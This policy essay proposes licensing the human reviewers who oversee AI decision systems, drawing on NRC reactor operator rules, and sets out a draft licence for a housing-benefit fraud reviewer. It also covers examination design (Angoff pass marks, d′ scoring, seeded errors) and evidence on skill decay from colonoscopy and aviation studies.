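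*§ 53.805 Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires these operators to be able to interpret plant data, evaluate emergency conditions, direct other staff and shut the reactor down. They must also pass an examination before they start. The plant writes and runs the training and examination programmes, but the NRC must approve both before use, and the plant must let an NRC representative attend the examinations, according to eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*.

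These operators mainly face less paperwork and less NRC supervision. A commenter objected that they should meet the same medical standards as other operators. The NRC disagreed because it does not expect them to have a role in safety functions, and so sees less need to ensure they are healthy enough to perform one. Drug and alcohol rules still apply. Another commenter called the simulator requirements overly burdensome for people with no safety functions and proposed moving these operators' training under the rules for unlicensed staff. The NRC refused because those rules do not require it to approve the training.

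Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* suggests that operators with the lighter licence and smaller crews could appreciably reduce running costs for some designs, especially small reactors in remote places. The NRC expects many designers to aim for the self-reliant class. The potential savings give them a good reason to make reactors that tolerate human mistakes, but also a reason to exaggerate how well their reactors do so. The regulator therefore has to decide which designs qualify.

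### When could an AI system qualify?

Part 53 rests on the principle that personal licensing can be lighter where the machine is safe without the person. The NRC explains that the key question is whether a plant's safe operation relies on the operator, not how autonomous the plant is. AI companies and their customers could easily confuse the two. A loan system that issues 100,000 decisions a month with no human help is highly autonomous, but if 1 per cent of them are wrong, it relies on a reviewer to catch 1,000 wrong decisions a month.

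Most systems that the new oversight laws cover would therefore fail the test. Gaube and colleagues describe the EU's oversight requirement as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. If the reviewer is there for that reason, the safety case depends on the reviewer. A deployer would contradict itself if it told one regulator that a human check makes its hiring tool acceptable and told another that the tool is safe enough for the human to need only a light licence.

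Some AI systems may not need a licensed overseer. For example, an AI controller might adjust the pumps in a heating plant to save energy, while a mechanical relief valve keeps the pressure within limits whatever the controller does. If nobody can disable the valve by mistake, the person watching the controller mostly keeps fuel costs down. That person should still understand the plant, but an individual government licence would be hard to justify.

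Decisions about people are more difficult because there is often no safe state to fall back on. Operators can usually shut down a reactor and keep it cool. In a benefits system, wrongly paying a claim costs taxpayers money, while wrongly stopping one may leave a family unable to pay its rent, and switching the system off does not help if payments stop with it.

A benefits agency could make its reviewer's job much like that of a generally licensed operator by restricting what the AI can do. Suppose the system may only clear claims for payment, up to a fixed weekly total, and the reviewer samples the cleared claims. Caseworkers would decide every other claim from scratch, as they did before the agency bought the system. An AI error could then waste a limited amount of money but could not take anything from a claimant. The arrangement would fail if caseworkers learned to treat claims the AI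 had not cleared as suspicious, or if those claims waited months longer.

A second AI model that checks the first would probably not be enough. Two models trained on similar data may miss the same errors. The NRC refused to list software controls as a route to the lighter licence, and by analogy a regulator should ask for protection that keeps working when the software is wrong. A fixed cap on payments is also software, but it is simple enough for an inspector to test thoroughly, which nobody can do with a large model.

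There is also no accepted way to assess the risk. A reactor designer can list the ways pumps and valves fail and estimate how often each one does, but an AI system may fail on an unusual kind of claim that nobody thought to include in the test. Until assessors have better methods, the lighter licence should go only to systems whose worst possible output is tolerable, rather than to those whose bad outputs seem rare. The regulator should make that decision before the system goes into use, because deployers would have the same reason to be lenient with themselves as businesses that judge their own reviewers under California's privacy rules.

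### Who examines and who issues

The simplest scheme would let employers certify their own overseers. One commenter asked the NRC to accept this for operators, and the NRC answered that the Atomic Energy Act does not allow it. The act requires the NRC to set uniform conditions for licensing operators, and those conditions would vary if each plant certified staff by its own process.

At existing plants, which follow the older Part 55 rules, the NRC administers and grades every initial examination itself. The newer Part 53 allows the plant to do both, even for operators who need individual licences, but the NRC reviews the graded examination before deciding whether to grant the licence. For generally licensed operators, the NRC approves the examination process but not the examination itself.

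| Operators | Who runs and grades the initial examination | What the NRC approves beforehand | How the licence is issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing plants, under Part 55 | The NRC | Training programme | By the NRC, to the individual |
| Part 53 plants that rely on operators | The plant may do both | Training programme, examination programme and each examination | By the NRC, to the individual |
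| Part 53 plants that do not rely on operators | The plant | Training and examination programmes | By the regulation, to everyone who qualifies |

The arrangement for generally licensed operators comes close to employer certification. The plant trains its staff, tests them and marks their answers, and under its approved programme it may excuse someone from the examination. The main safeguards are that the NRC can attend, suspend an individual's licence and inspect the records. The plant must keep each operator's answers and grades for as long as the person works there. One commenter wanted to drop the requirement to keep answers, noting that the US Navy does not include them in its qualification records. The NRC retained the requirement so that inspectors could check the results later.

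An employer that examines its own staff has a reason to pass them, particularly when it is short of people. At a self-reliant plant, passing a weak operator should do limited harm, because the plant is supposed to stay safe even if the operator is incompetent. An AI reviewer's employer has the same incentive but lacks that protection. If a benefits agency passes a weak reviewer, the errors that the reviewer misses directly affect claimants.

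An independent examining body would take marking away from the employer, but it could have its own conflict of interest. A company that sells a training course and also runs the examination has reason to teach the answers and pass its customers. Competition among issuers, as in the AI driver's licence proposal, would make this worse. It would be safer to have separate organisations train and examine candidates, and to have the regulator assign candidates to examiners, so that examiners gained nothing by being lenient.

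The state could also examine everyone itself, as the NRC does at existing plants. One of the NRC's reasons for letting plants run the examinations under Part 53 is the burden of scheduling them. That burden could be much greater for AI, because there may be thousands of systems, each with its own data and procedures. A regulator would need the deployer's help to write a realistic test. The deployer could supply old cases and explain its procedures, while an outside examiner chose which cases to use, planted the errors and marked the results.

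### A draft licence for a benefit-fraud reviewer

Suppose a state benefits agency uses an AI system to score housing-benefit claims for signs of fraud. For each claim, the system proposes paying, asking for documents, suspending payment or recovering money already paid. A reviewer must approve any proposal that would leave the claimant worse off. The reviewer's licence might read as follows.

1. The holder may approve or reject the system's proposals to suspend, reduce or recover a benefit. The holder may also ask for further evidence, order payment to continue in the meantime, and halt the system's proposals for any type of claim that it appears to be getting wrong.
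2. The endorsement on this licence is valid for the named fraud-scoring system, as the named agency uses it, and for housing benefit only.
3. The holder may not approve proposals in batches, review a case in which he or she made an earlier decision, refer a claimant for prosecution, or direct other reviewers.
4. The endorsement ends when the holder leaves the agency or moves to a job that does not involve reviewing. The licence itself remains valid, and the holder may apply to add another endorsement.
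5. The licensing authority issues this licence and each endorsement after an examination that the agency has neither set nor marked.

The reviewer needs an individual licence because the system can stop payments that someone needs for rent, and the reviewer is responsible for noticing when it is wrong. If the agency redesigned the system so that it could only approve claims, a general licence would probably be enough.

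The power to halt proposals resembles the generally licensed operator's duty to be able to shut down a reactor. It works only if payments continue during the halt, which the agency's procedures would have to guarantee. Otherwise, reviewers would hesitate to use the power, knowing that it could leave hundreds of families without money. Batch approval is banned because a person who approves fifty suspensions with one click has not reviewed any of them. The licence does not cover prosecution because prosecution requires a higher standard of proof and different training.

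The licensing law would also have to specify what happens when an unlicensed person approves the suspension of a claimant's payments. The agency might treat a fine as a routine expense. It would be more effective to void the suspension, so that payments resume until a licensed reviewer has looked at the case.

The choice of issuer needs some care in this example because the deployer is part of the government. If the ministry that pays the benefit also licensed the reviewers, it would be certifying its own staff while under pressure to report savings from fraud detection. The licensing authority should therefore be outside that ministry and have its own budget, none of which should depend on how much money the reviewers recover.

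## The entrance examination

An entrance examination for overseers has to show whether a candidate can find an AI system's mistakes. An examining body would have to write one from scratch. The most useful guide is the NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), written for staff who judge the examinations that nuclear plants write for new types of reactor, where operators will do a different job from those at existing plants. The order of work is similar for an overseers' examination, although catching bad benefit decisions is not much like running a reactor. The examiner analyses the job, decides how to test each part, writes and tries out the questions, and sets a pass mark.

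The candidate in the examples below is the housing-benefit reviewer from the draft licence.

### Checklist or performance test

A regulator could avoid most of this work by using a checklist. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a list of questions about hiring systems under the EU's AI Act, includes a question about how overseers are trained to interpret the system's output correctly. A company could answer with a course outline and an attendance sheet, which wouldn't show whether its overseers can do so.

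Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, weigh checklists against tests of overseers' performance. A checklist is cheap, and an ordinary auditor can complete it. But the list has no natural end, since an auditor could always add another required skill or a maximum shift length. Without concrete standards, a company can also defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. Performance tests require people trained in running experiments, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear whether to repeat the tests after every software update or change of staff.

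As one compromise, they suggest starting with the checklist and testing performance only where its results are unclear. This could work for inspecting a company, but it suits licensing badly because a weak reviewer may have attended the same course as a strong one. Their paperwork would then look identical, and nothing on the checklist would trigger the test. A licensing authority could instead use a checklist to confirm that the workplace has a working stop button and gives reviewers enough time, and use a performance test to assess each candidate. Cost is also less of an obstacle in licensing, because an examiner can use the same cases for many candidates.

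### Analysing the job

The NRC's guidance begins with a list of the knowledge, skills and abilities the job requires. Experts may then rate each task for frequency, difficulty, importance and risk, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Rating these separately keeps rare but dangerous tasks in the examination. For example, a benefits reviewer might halt a whole category of proposals only once a year, but failing to do so could cut off benefits to hundreds of families.

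Published research gives an examiner little to base questions on. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu note in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that most studies of oversight are conceptual or use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. The examiner would therefore have to observe reviewers at work and read the files of decisions that tribunals later overturned.

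The job analysis should produce a list of errors that a reviewer must catch. For the benefits reviewer it might include:

- a late tax record that makes a claimant's income appear to have fallen;
- a file that combines the records of two people with the same name;
- a proposal based on last year's income limit;
- a suspicious gap in the records that a letter in the file explains;
- a series of proposals that each look defensible but together single out one type of claimant.

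Some of these errors are in the system's input data. Gaube and colleagues give a hiring example in which managers can see a warning about poor audio and transcription errors, and must decide for each applicant whether the AI's evaluation is fit to use. A manager who checks only whether the conclusion sounds reasonable could miss a bad transcript. No single case reveals the last error on the list, so the examiner would have to present a series of cases and see whether the candidate halts the proposals.

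Some errors may be serious enough to fail a candidate whatever the total score. The NRC revised its rules on such errors in *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, its manual for existing plants. According to NRC slides on the revision, more than one "critical performance deficiency" fails the simulator test. An examiner may also recommend failing a candidate for a single deficiency with serious safety consequences, even if the total score is a pass. If the standard for AI reviewers is to catch 90 per cent of errors, a good reviewer will miss about ten in every hundred, some of them harmful. Automatic failure should therefore apply only to errors that no competent reviewer would miss, such as approving a suspension when the first page of the file proves the claimant is entitled to the money.

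### The knowledge test

A written test is suitable for facts and simple reasoning, such as the benefit rules, the sources of the system's data and the claimant's right of appeal. It can also show whether candidates understand error rates. Suppose 1 per cent of claimants are committing fraud, and the system flags all of them along with 2 per cent of honest claimants. Of 10,000 claimants, it flags 100 who are committing fraud and 198 who are honest. A candidate who thinks most flagged claimants are guilty will probably approve too many suspensions.

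A written test cannot show whether someone resists automation bias. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review which found that even experts follow incorrect advice from automated aids and miss problems the aids fail to flag, and that training has not prevented this.

The pass mark should depend on how hard the questions are. The most common way to set it is the Angoff method, which William Angoff proposed in 1971:

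1. A panel of people who know the job describes a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough for a licence.
2. For each question, each judge imagines 100 such candidates and estimates how many would answer correctly.
3. The examiner averages the judges' estimates for each question, then averages across the questions to get the pass mark.

If the judges' average estimates for the three questions on a test were 90, 70 and 50 per cent, the pass mark would be 70 per cent. In many versions of this method, the judges also discuss their estimates and revise them.

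Yim and Shin (2020), in *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, had 16 nursing professors use the method to set pass marks for two mock versions of South Korea's 295-question nursing examination. The resulting marks were 74.4 and 76.8 per cent, with standard errors of 2.2 and 1.6 points. The real examination has a fixed pass mark of 60 per cent, and about 96 per cent of candidates pass. The panel's higher marks suggest that the fixed mark may be too low, but commercial publishers wrote the mock papers, which may have been easier than the real one.

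*Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* objects that estimating how a borderline person would answer each question is practically impossible. Judges do disagree about it. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) asked ten lecturers to rate the same 120 questions without discussing them. Their individual pass marks averaged 69 per cent but ranged from 59 to 81, so a candidate who scored 70 would have passed under some judges and failed under others. The study estimated that reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, would rise from 0.53 with four judges to 0.85 with twenty.

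Five language models given the same task also averaged 69. Their estimates were closer to one another than the lecturers' were, and tracked the questions' actual difficulty somewhat better. Models could be a cheap check on a small panel, although their agreement may only mean that they make the same mistakes. An examiner testing whether people can catch AI errors should be especially reluctant to use AI to set the passing standard.

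The NRC's guidance allows the pass mark to be based on ratings of "barely qualified" candidates. It also allows any pass mark of 80 per cent or more without further justification, which would let through an examination made up of very easy questions. It does not allow pass marks that depend on how other candidates scored, which would license some operators even from a weak group.

### The practical test

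In the practical test, candidates review realistic cases and decide which of the AI's proposals are wrong. Gan and Gan recommend cases that the candidates have not seen and that someone independent has already judged. For the benefits reviewer, three experienced caseworkers could each decide the cases without seeing the AI's proposals, and the examiner could use the cases on which they agree. Leaving out the disputed cases makes the examination somewhat easier than the job. Some questions, such as whether a decision is fair, may have no agreed answer.

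Natural errors may be too rare to fill an examination, so the examiner can plant errors in cases otherwise known to be sound. It would be better to feed the system an outdated tax record and keep the proposal it produces than to edit the proposal by hand, because candidates might learn to recognise clumsy edits instead of benefit errors.

Airport security screening is a possible model for the examination, although looking for a knife in a suitcase is simpler than judging a claim. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes a test of 124 certified screeners with 128 X-ray images of bags. Half the bags contained a gun, a knife, an improvised bomb or explosive material, with 16 images of each type. Each item appeared once in an easy view and once rotated. None of the items came from the airport's training system, so screeners could not pass by remembering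 them.

The sound cases matter as much as the faulty ones. In a test with only faulty cases, a candidate who flagged everything would get full marks, then go to work and stop every proposal in the queue. A combined measure called the sensitivity index, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), uses both kinds of case:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. The formula assumes that each case seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree, that faulty cases seem more wrong on average than sound ones, and that the reviewer flags any case above some threshold. The value of d′ is the distance between the two averages. A reviewer who flags everything, or flags at random, has a d′ of zero.

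Gan and Gan calculate that detecting 90 per cent of errors with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate requires a d′ of 2.926 (1.282 + 1.645, summed before rounding).

The regulator should set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate as well as a pass mark in d′, because d′ measures how well a reviewer tells errors from sound cases but not how cautious the reviewer is. Someone who catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound cases has a d′ of 2.12, and so does someone who catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 20 per cent. The second reviewer would protect more claimants but send twice as many sound proposals back for more work.

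A perfect score causes a problem because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, corrects for this by adding half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of cases, and does the same for false alarms. A candidate who catches all 100 errors then has a detection rate of 100.5/101, or about 99.5 per cent.

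The examination only estimates a reviewer's d′. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25 for a reviewer who catches half the errors at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. For one who catches 90 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, the same formula gives about 0.27, so a reviewer whose true d′ is 2.926 would usually score between about 2.4 and 3.5. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, because a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means only about five mistakes in 100. With 400 sound cases, the standard error for the stronger reviewer falls to about 0.20.

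All these figures assume that impressions of faulty and sound cases vary by the same amount. An examiner can check this assumption with trial candidates and, if it is wrong, use a different index.

More sound cases would also make the test more realistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners detect fewer threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report one. A candidate who catches 90 per cent of errors in a test where half the cases are faulty may therefore catch fewer at work. Matching the real error rate would be too expensive. If 5 per cent of the system's proposals are wrong, a test with 100 faulty cases would need 2,000 cases in total. A reasonable compromise is to use four sound cases for every faulty one and not tell candidates the proportion.

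### With and without the checking tool

Many reviewers will also have a checking tool that flags proposals that seem to conflict with the file. The examiner should test each candidate both with and without the tool, using different cases each time. In a simulated example by Gan and Gan, staff detect 91.1 per cent of errors with the tool and 50 per cent without it, at the same false-alarm rate. An examiner who tested them only with the tool would license people who miss half the errors whenever it fails. Staney reads Colorado's adopted rules as barring AI from assisting the reviewer. If so, the test without the tool matches the job there.

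The unaided test should use the kinds of cases that reviewers would face if the tool failed. If the tool is likely to fail on new kinds of claims, testing candidates on familiar ones would make the test too easy. Candidates should have to pass each test separately, since averaging the scores could pass someone who does well with the tool but poorly without it.

Scoring the tool alone on the same cases lets the examiner estimate how well the candidate should do with it. In Gan and Gan's model, the square of a person's d′ with the tool should equal the sum of the squares of the person's unaided d′ and the tool's d′. If the candidate scores 2.0 alone and the tool scores 2.5, they should reach about 3.2 together. If they reach only 2.5, the candidate may simply be copying the tool. But the two may also be catching the same errors, or the tool may give only a yes or no, which is less informative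 than a graded score.

An examiner could test for copying more directly by having candidates decide first, then showing them the tool's recommendation and letting them change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at cases where a person's first decision differs from the AI's recommendation, and compares how often people accept the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. A candidate who switches on 80 per cent of the cases where the tool is right and 10 per cent of those where it is wrong is using it well. One who switches on 80 and 75 per cent is mostly obeying it. The tool should also give no warning on some faulty cases, to show whether the candidate assumes that a case without a warning is sound.

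### Wrong passes and wrong failures

Every examination passes some people who should fail and fails some who should pass, and short tests make many errors of both kinds. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* calls the first group "false competent" and the second "false incompetent".

A candidate who is right 90 per cent of the time has about a 74 per cent chance of passing a test with ten cases and a pass mark of nine. The probability of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and the probability of getting exactly nine right is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 39 per cent. The table gives the results for this candidate and for a weaker one, assuming that the cases are equally difficult and independent of each other.

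| Cases | Pass mark | Right 90% of the time: chance of passing | Right 80% of the time: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 74% | 38% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 68% |
| 100 | 86 | 93% | 8% |

Lowering the pass mark on the short test lets more good candidates pass, but also most of the weak ones. Only a longer test reduces both errors. If 100 good and 100 weak candidates took the ten-case test with a pass mark of nine, about 112 would pass, and 38 of them, a third, would be weak. On the 100-case test, about 101 would pass, 8 of them weak.

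Retakes make wrong passes more common. A weak candidate allowed three attempts would have about a 76 per cent chance of passing the ten-case test and about a 22 per cent chance of passing the 100-case test. An authority that allows retakes should require more training between attempts and use new cases each time.

The same calculation applies to d′. Suppose that good candidates detect 90 per cent of errors, weak ones detect 80 per cent, and both wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound cases. The good candidates' true d′ is then 2.926. If that were the pass mark on a test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases, about half of them would fail, because their scores fall equally above and below it. With a pass mark of 2.7, about 80 per cent of good candidates and 20 per cent of weak ones would pass. Adding 300 sound cases would change these figures to about 87 and 12 per cent.

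At six minutes a case, a 200-case test takes 20 hours, and testing candidates both with and without the tool doubles that. An authority could save time by stopping early for candidates who are clearly good or clearly bad and giving the full test only to those near the pass mark. Where it sets the mark depends on whether it thinks it is worse to pass a bad reviewer, which harms claimants, or to fail a good one, which takes away someone's job and leaves the agency short of staff. The mark should probably be strict for decisions that can leave a family without rent money.

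### What an examination misses

Even a precise examination may predict job performance poorly. According to the NRC's guidance, the best way to find out would be to hire every candidate, including those who failed, and compare their scores with their later performance. That would be dangerous at a reactor and unfair to claimants at a benefits agency. The practical alternative is to examine existing staff and see whether those with better scores do better work. The guidance notes that correlations above 0.3 are uncommon in applied settings, so a good score should not excuse a reviewer from later checks, such as seeded errors in live work.

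A test with seeded errors measures only whether candidates catch the kinds of error the examiner planted. This is a particular problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail, because it is built to work without step-by-step instructions. An examiner can add errors from appeals and from other agencies, and ask people who did not write the original list to look for new ones, but the test will still miss failures that nobody has imagined. The examiner could also include a few kinds of error that the syllabus never mentions and score them separately. A candidate who catches nearly all the familiar errors but few of the others has probably just learned the list.

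A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors in a quiet examination room may do much worse with 200 cases to clear by noon. The NRC warns in its guidance that a simulator may be less useful if it is less mentally demanding than the real job. The practical test should therefore run at the deployer's pace, with ordinary interruptions, and last long enough to compare the candidate's performance in the first hour with the last. The endorsement could state the pace at which the holder passed, so that a deployer could not double the workload and still rely on the result.

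**Willingness to overrule a superior.** *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. A test of error detection mainly measures knowledge. A reviewer may recognise that a suspension is wrong and still approve it because the team leader wants the queue cleared. An examiner could have an actor play the team leader and press the candidate to approve a faulty proposal. In other cases the actor should have good evidence that the candidate is wrong, so that candidates cannot pass by always refusing to give way. But candidates would know that the argument is staged and that nobody can sack them for disagreeing. Legal protection from retaliation, as in Colorado's August draft, would probably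 do more to make overseers willing to overrule a superior.

**Leaked cases.** Candidates talk to each other, and a training company could pay them to remember the questions. The NRC's guidance recommends writing more questions than one test needs and selecting them partly at random, while still covering every important part of the job. For AI reviewers, the examiner should also exclude cases from the candidate's own office, since the candidate may have worked on them. Mixing new cases with old ones in each sitting would help detect leaks. If candidates suddenly do much better on the old cases than on new ones of similar difficulty, the examiner should retire the old cases and retest anyone whose pass depended on them.

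## Recent practice and recertification

A benefits reviewer who passes the examination in January might fail it in December for lack of practice. Before the agency bought its fraud-scoring system, the reviewer decided dozens of claims a week from scratch and learned from appeals which decisions had been wrong. Now the reviewer reads the system's proposals, most of which are sound. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies her point to AI agents and adds that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the underlying skill. A reviewer hired after the system arrived might never have decided a claim without it.

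An authority that wants licences to remain a reliable sign of competence after the first year has to know how fast reviewing skill fades, how much practice preserves it and when to retest it. The evidence on all three is thin, and most of it comes from other occupations.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The closest evidence comes from medicine, although looking for growths in a bowel is only an analogy for judging benefit claims. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

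The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. It fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

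The detection rate was 25.3 per cent on days with AI, about 3 points higher than on days without it, but both rates were lower than before the tool was introduced. A manager who compared only the two kinds of day would have missed this decline and concluded that the tool raised detection. A deployer can make the same mistake by comparing its reviewers' performance with and without a checking tool after they have come to depend on it.

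The study cannot prove that the doctors lost skill, because no similar group worked without AI over the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, which could partly be regression to the mean. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, so they may have hurried. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations. Its search found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

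Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have been less attentive rather than less able. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that over-reliance on AI left them less motivated and less focused. The researchers also argue against other trends over time on the grounds that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, but this makes rapid skill loss less likely too. The doctors had also kept practising, with 795 unaided diagnostic colonoscopies in the earlier period and 648 in the later one, so a licensing rule based only on the number of unaided cases would have revealed little wrong.

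A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

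This trial had no group without AI either. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But most of their doctors did dozens of colonoscopies in the final phase, so they could have regained any lost skill while the researchers were still measuring. Even a temporary loss would matter to a benefits agency whose checking tool fails, because its reviewers would need to find errors without it immediately.

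*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a Japanese study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years that also found no decline. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients kept improving without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Over three years, doctors could have improved for unrelated reasons. Together, the studies justify checking whether reviewers' skill lasts, but they do not show how often a regulator should check.

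### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than AI overseers have. Gan and Gan summarise research on how well pilots still fly by hand, which is again only an analogy for reviewing decisions. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found in simulator tests that manual handling was related to recent flying experience. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that recent practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. If reviewing is similar, even someone with twenty years in the benefits office should be retested. Neither result proves that practice caused the better flying, since pilots who are good at manual flight may choose to do more of it.

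Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on automation retained their ability to control the aircraft by hand better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. A 1998 research review by Arthur and colleagues also found that unused skills fade faster in cognitive tasks than in physical ones. Reviewing a claim is almost entirely cognitive, so reviewers' skills may fade sooner than pilots' manual control.

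### How a better checker can weaken its users

An employer may let skill fade without being careless. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff find errors with help from an automated checker. In each period, the organisation decides how much to spend on practice and training. It anticipates the loss of skill and bears all the losses from missed errors, so it has no selfish reason to underspend.

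Staff and the checker both contribute evidence, but extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty. In the model, untrained staff with the weakest checker would catch about 47 per cent of errors, and the skill that the organisation chooses to maintain raises this to 86.8 per cent. With the strongest checker, untrained staff would catch about 99 per cent, and the same skill would add less than one point. The organisation therefore stops paying for practice, which leaves its staff poorly prepared when the checker fails.

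| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | All | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results are simulated, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and nobody has observed them in a real organisation. The failure in the table comes after a long period of normal operation, when staff have the least skill in reserve. Untrained people working alone would catch about 13 per cent of errors, so staff with the strongest checker are only slightly better than novices when the failure begins. They recover because the organisation starts rebuilding their skill immediately.

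The result depends on several conditions:

- Human skill must add information while the checker works, and a better checker must make that skill less useful. Some tools do the opposite and make expert interpretation more valuable.
- The false-alarm rate must be above about 2.3 per cent, or the checker must be good enough for untrained people using it to catch at least half the errors.
- Skill must fade without practice. The simulation assumes a loss of 15 per cent per period.
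- The organisation must notice that the checker has failed. The model also leaves out automation bias.

The size of the effect also depends on the chosen numbers, including the fraction of time the checker is unavailable, which is set at one fifth. If the checker failed less often, the organisation would have even less reason to maintain skill.

In this model, a better checker is still worth buying. Over a long run that includes periods when the checker fails, the organisation misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the strongest checker and 15.0 per cent with the weakest. A regulator should therefore set a minimum for unaided skill and let deployers buy good tools. Requiring staff to catch at least half the errors whenever the checker fails would add nothing to the organisation's costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 per cent with the strongest.

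Real deployers have more reason to economise than the one in the model. When the benefits agency wrongly stops a payment, the claimant goes without rent money and the agency may pay only for an appeal. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation with the middle checker detects 50 per cent of errors at first failure, but only 23 per cent if it bears just 30 per cent of the harm.

### Rules that require recent practice

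Nuclear and airline regulators set minimums for practice. Under the American reactor rules, which Gan and Gan quote, a licensed operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision before returning to normal duty. Every operator also takes an operating test and practises specified abnormal events each year, using a simulator for the events where necessary. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

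A minimum-hours rule would be easy to copy for AI reviewers but would achieve little. A reviewer could spend 60 hours a quarter approving proposals that a checking tool had already cleared, while losing the skill to review them unaided. The pilots' rule is a better model because it counts complete manoeuvres instead of time on duty. The equivalent for a reviewer is a full decision made from the file, without using the tool or seeing the system's proposal.

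Regulators also need to know whether the practice takes place. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. In 2016 the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation reported that the agency had no procedure for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying. The agency also could not easily find out how often they did it. Practice should be easier to track for AI reviewers, because case-management software can record which documents they opened and whether the checking tool was on.

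Live cases alone make poor practice. If 5 per cent of the system's proposals are wrong, a reviewer who decides 20 cases a week unaided will see about one case a week that the system got wrong, and may never learn whether their decision was right. Practice sets can include more errors and give reviewers the answers immediately afterwards. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 analysis by McGaghie and colleagues in which simulation with deliberate practice taught doctors specific skills better than traditional clinical training.

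A recency requirement for the benefits reviewer might therefore be to review 60 cases a quarter unaided, 15 of them faulty, and to see the correct answers at the end of each session. At six minutes a case, that takes six hours a quarter. The figure of 60 is a guess, and the authority should raise it if reviewers who meet it still do badly in later tests.

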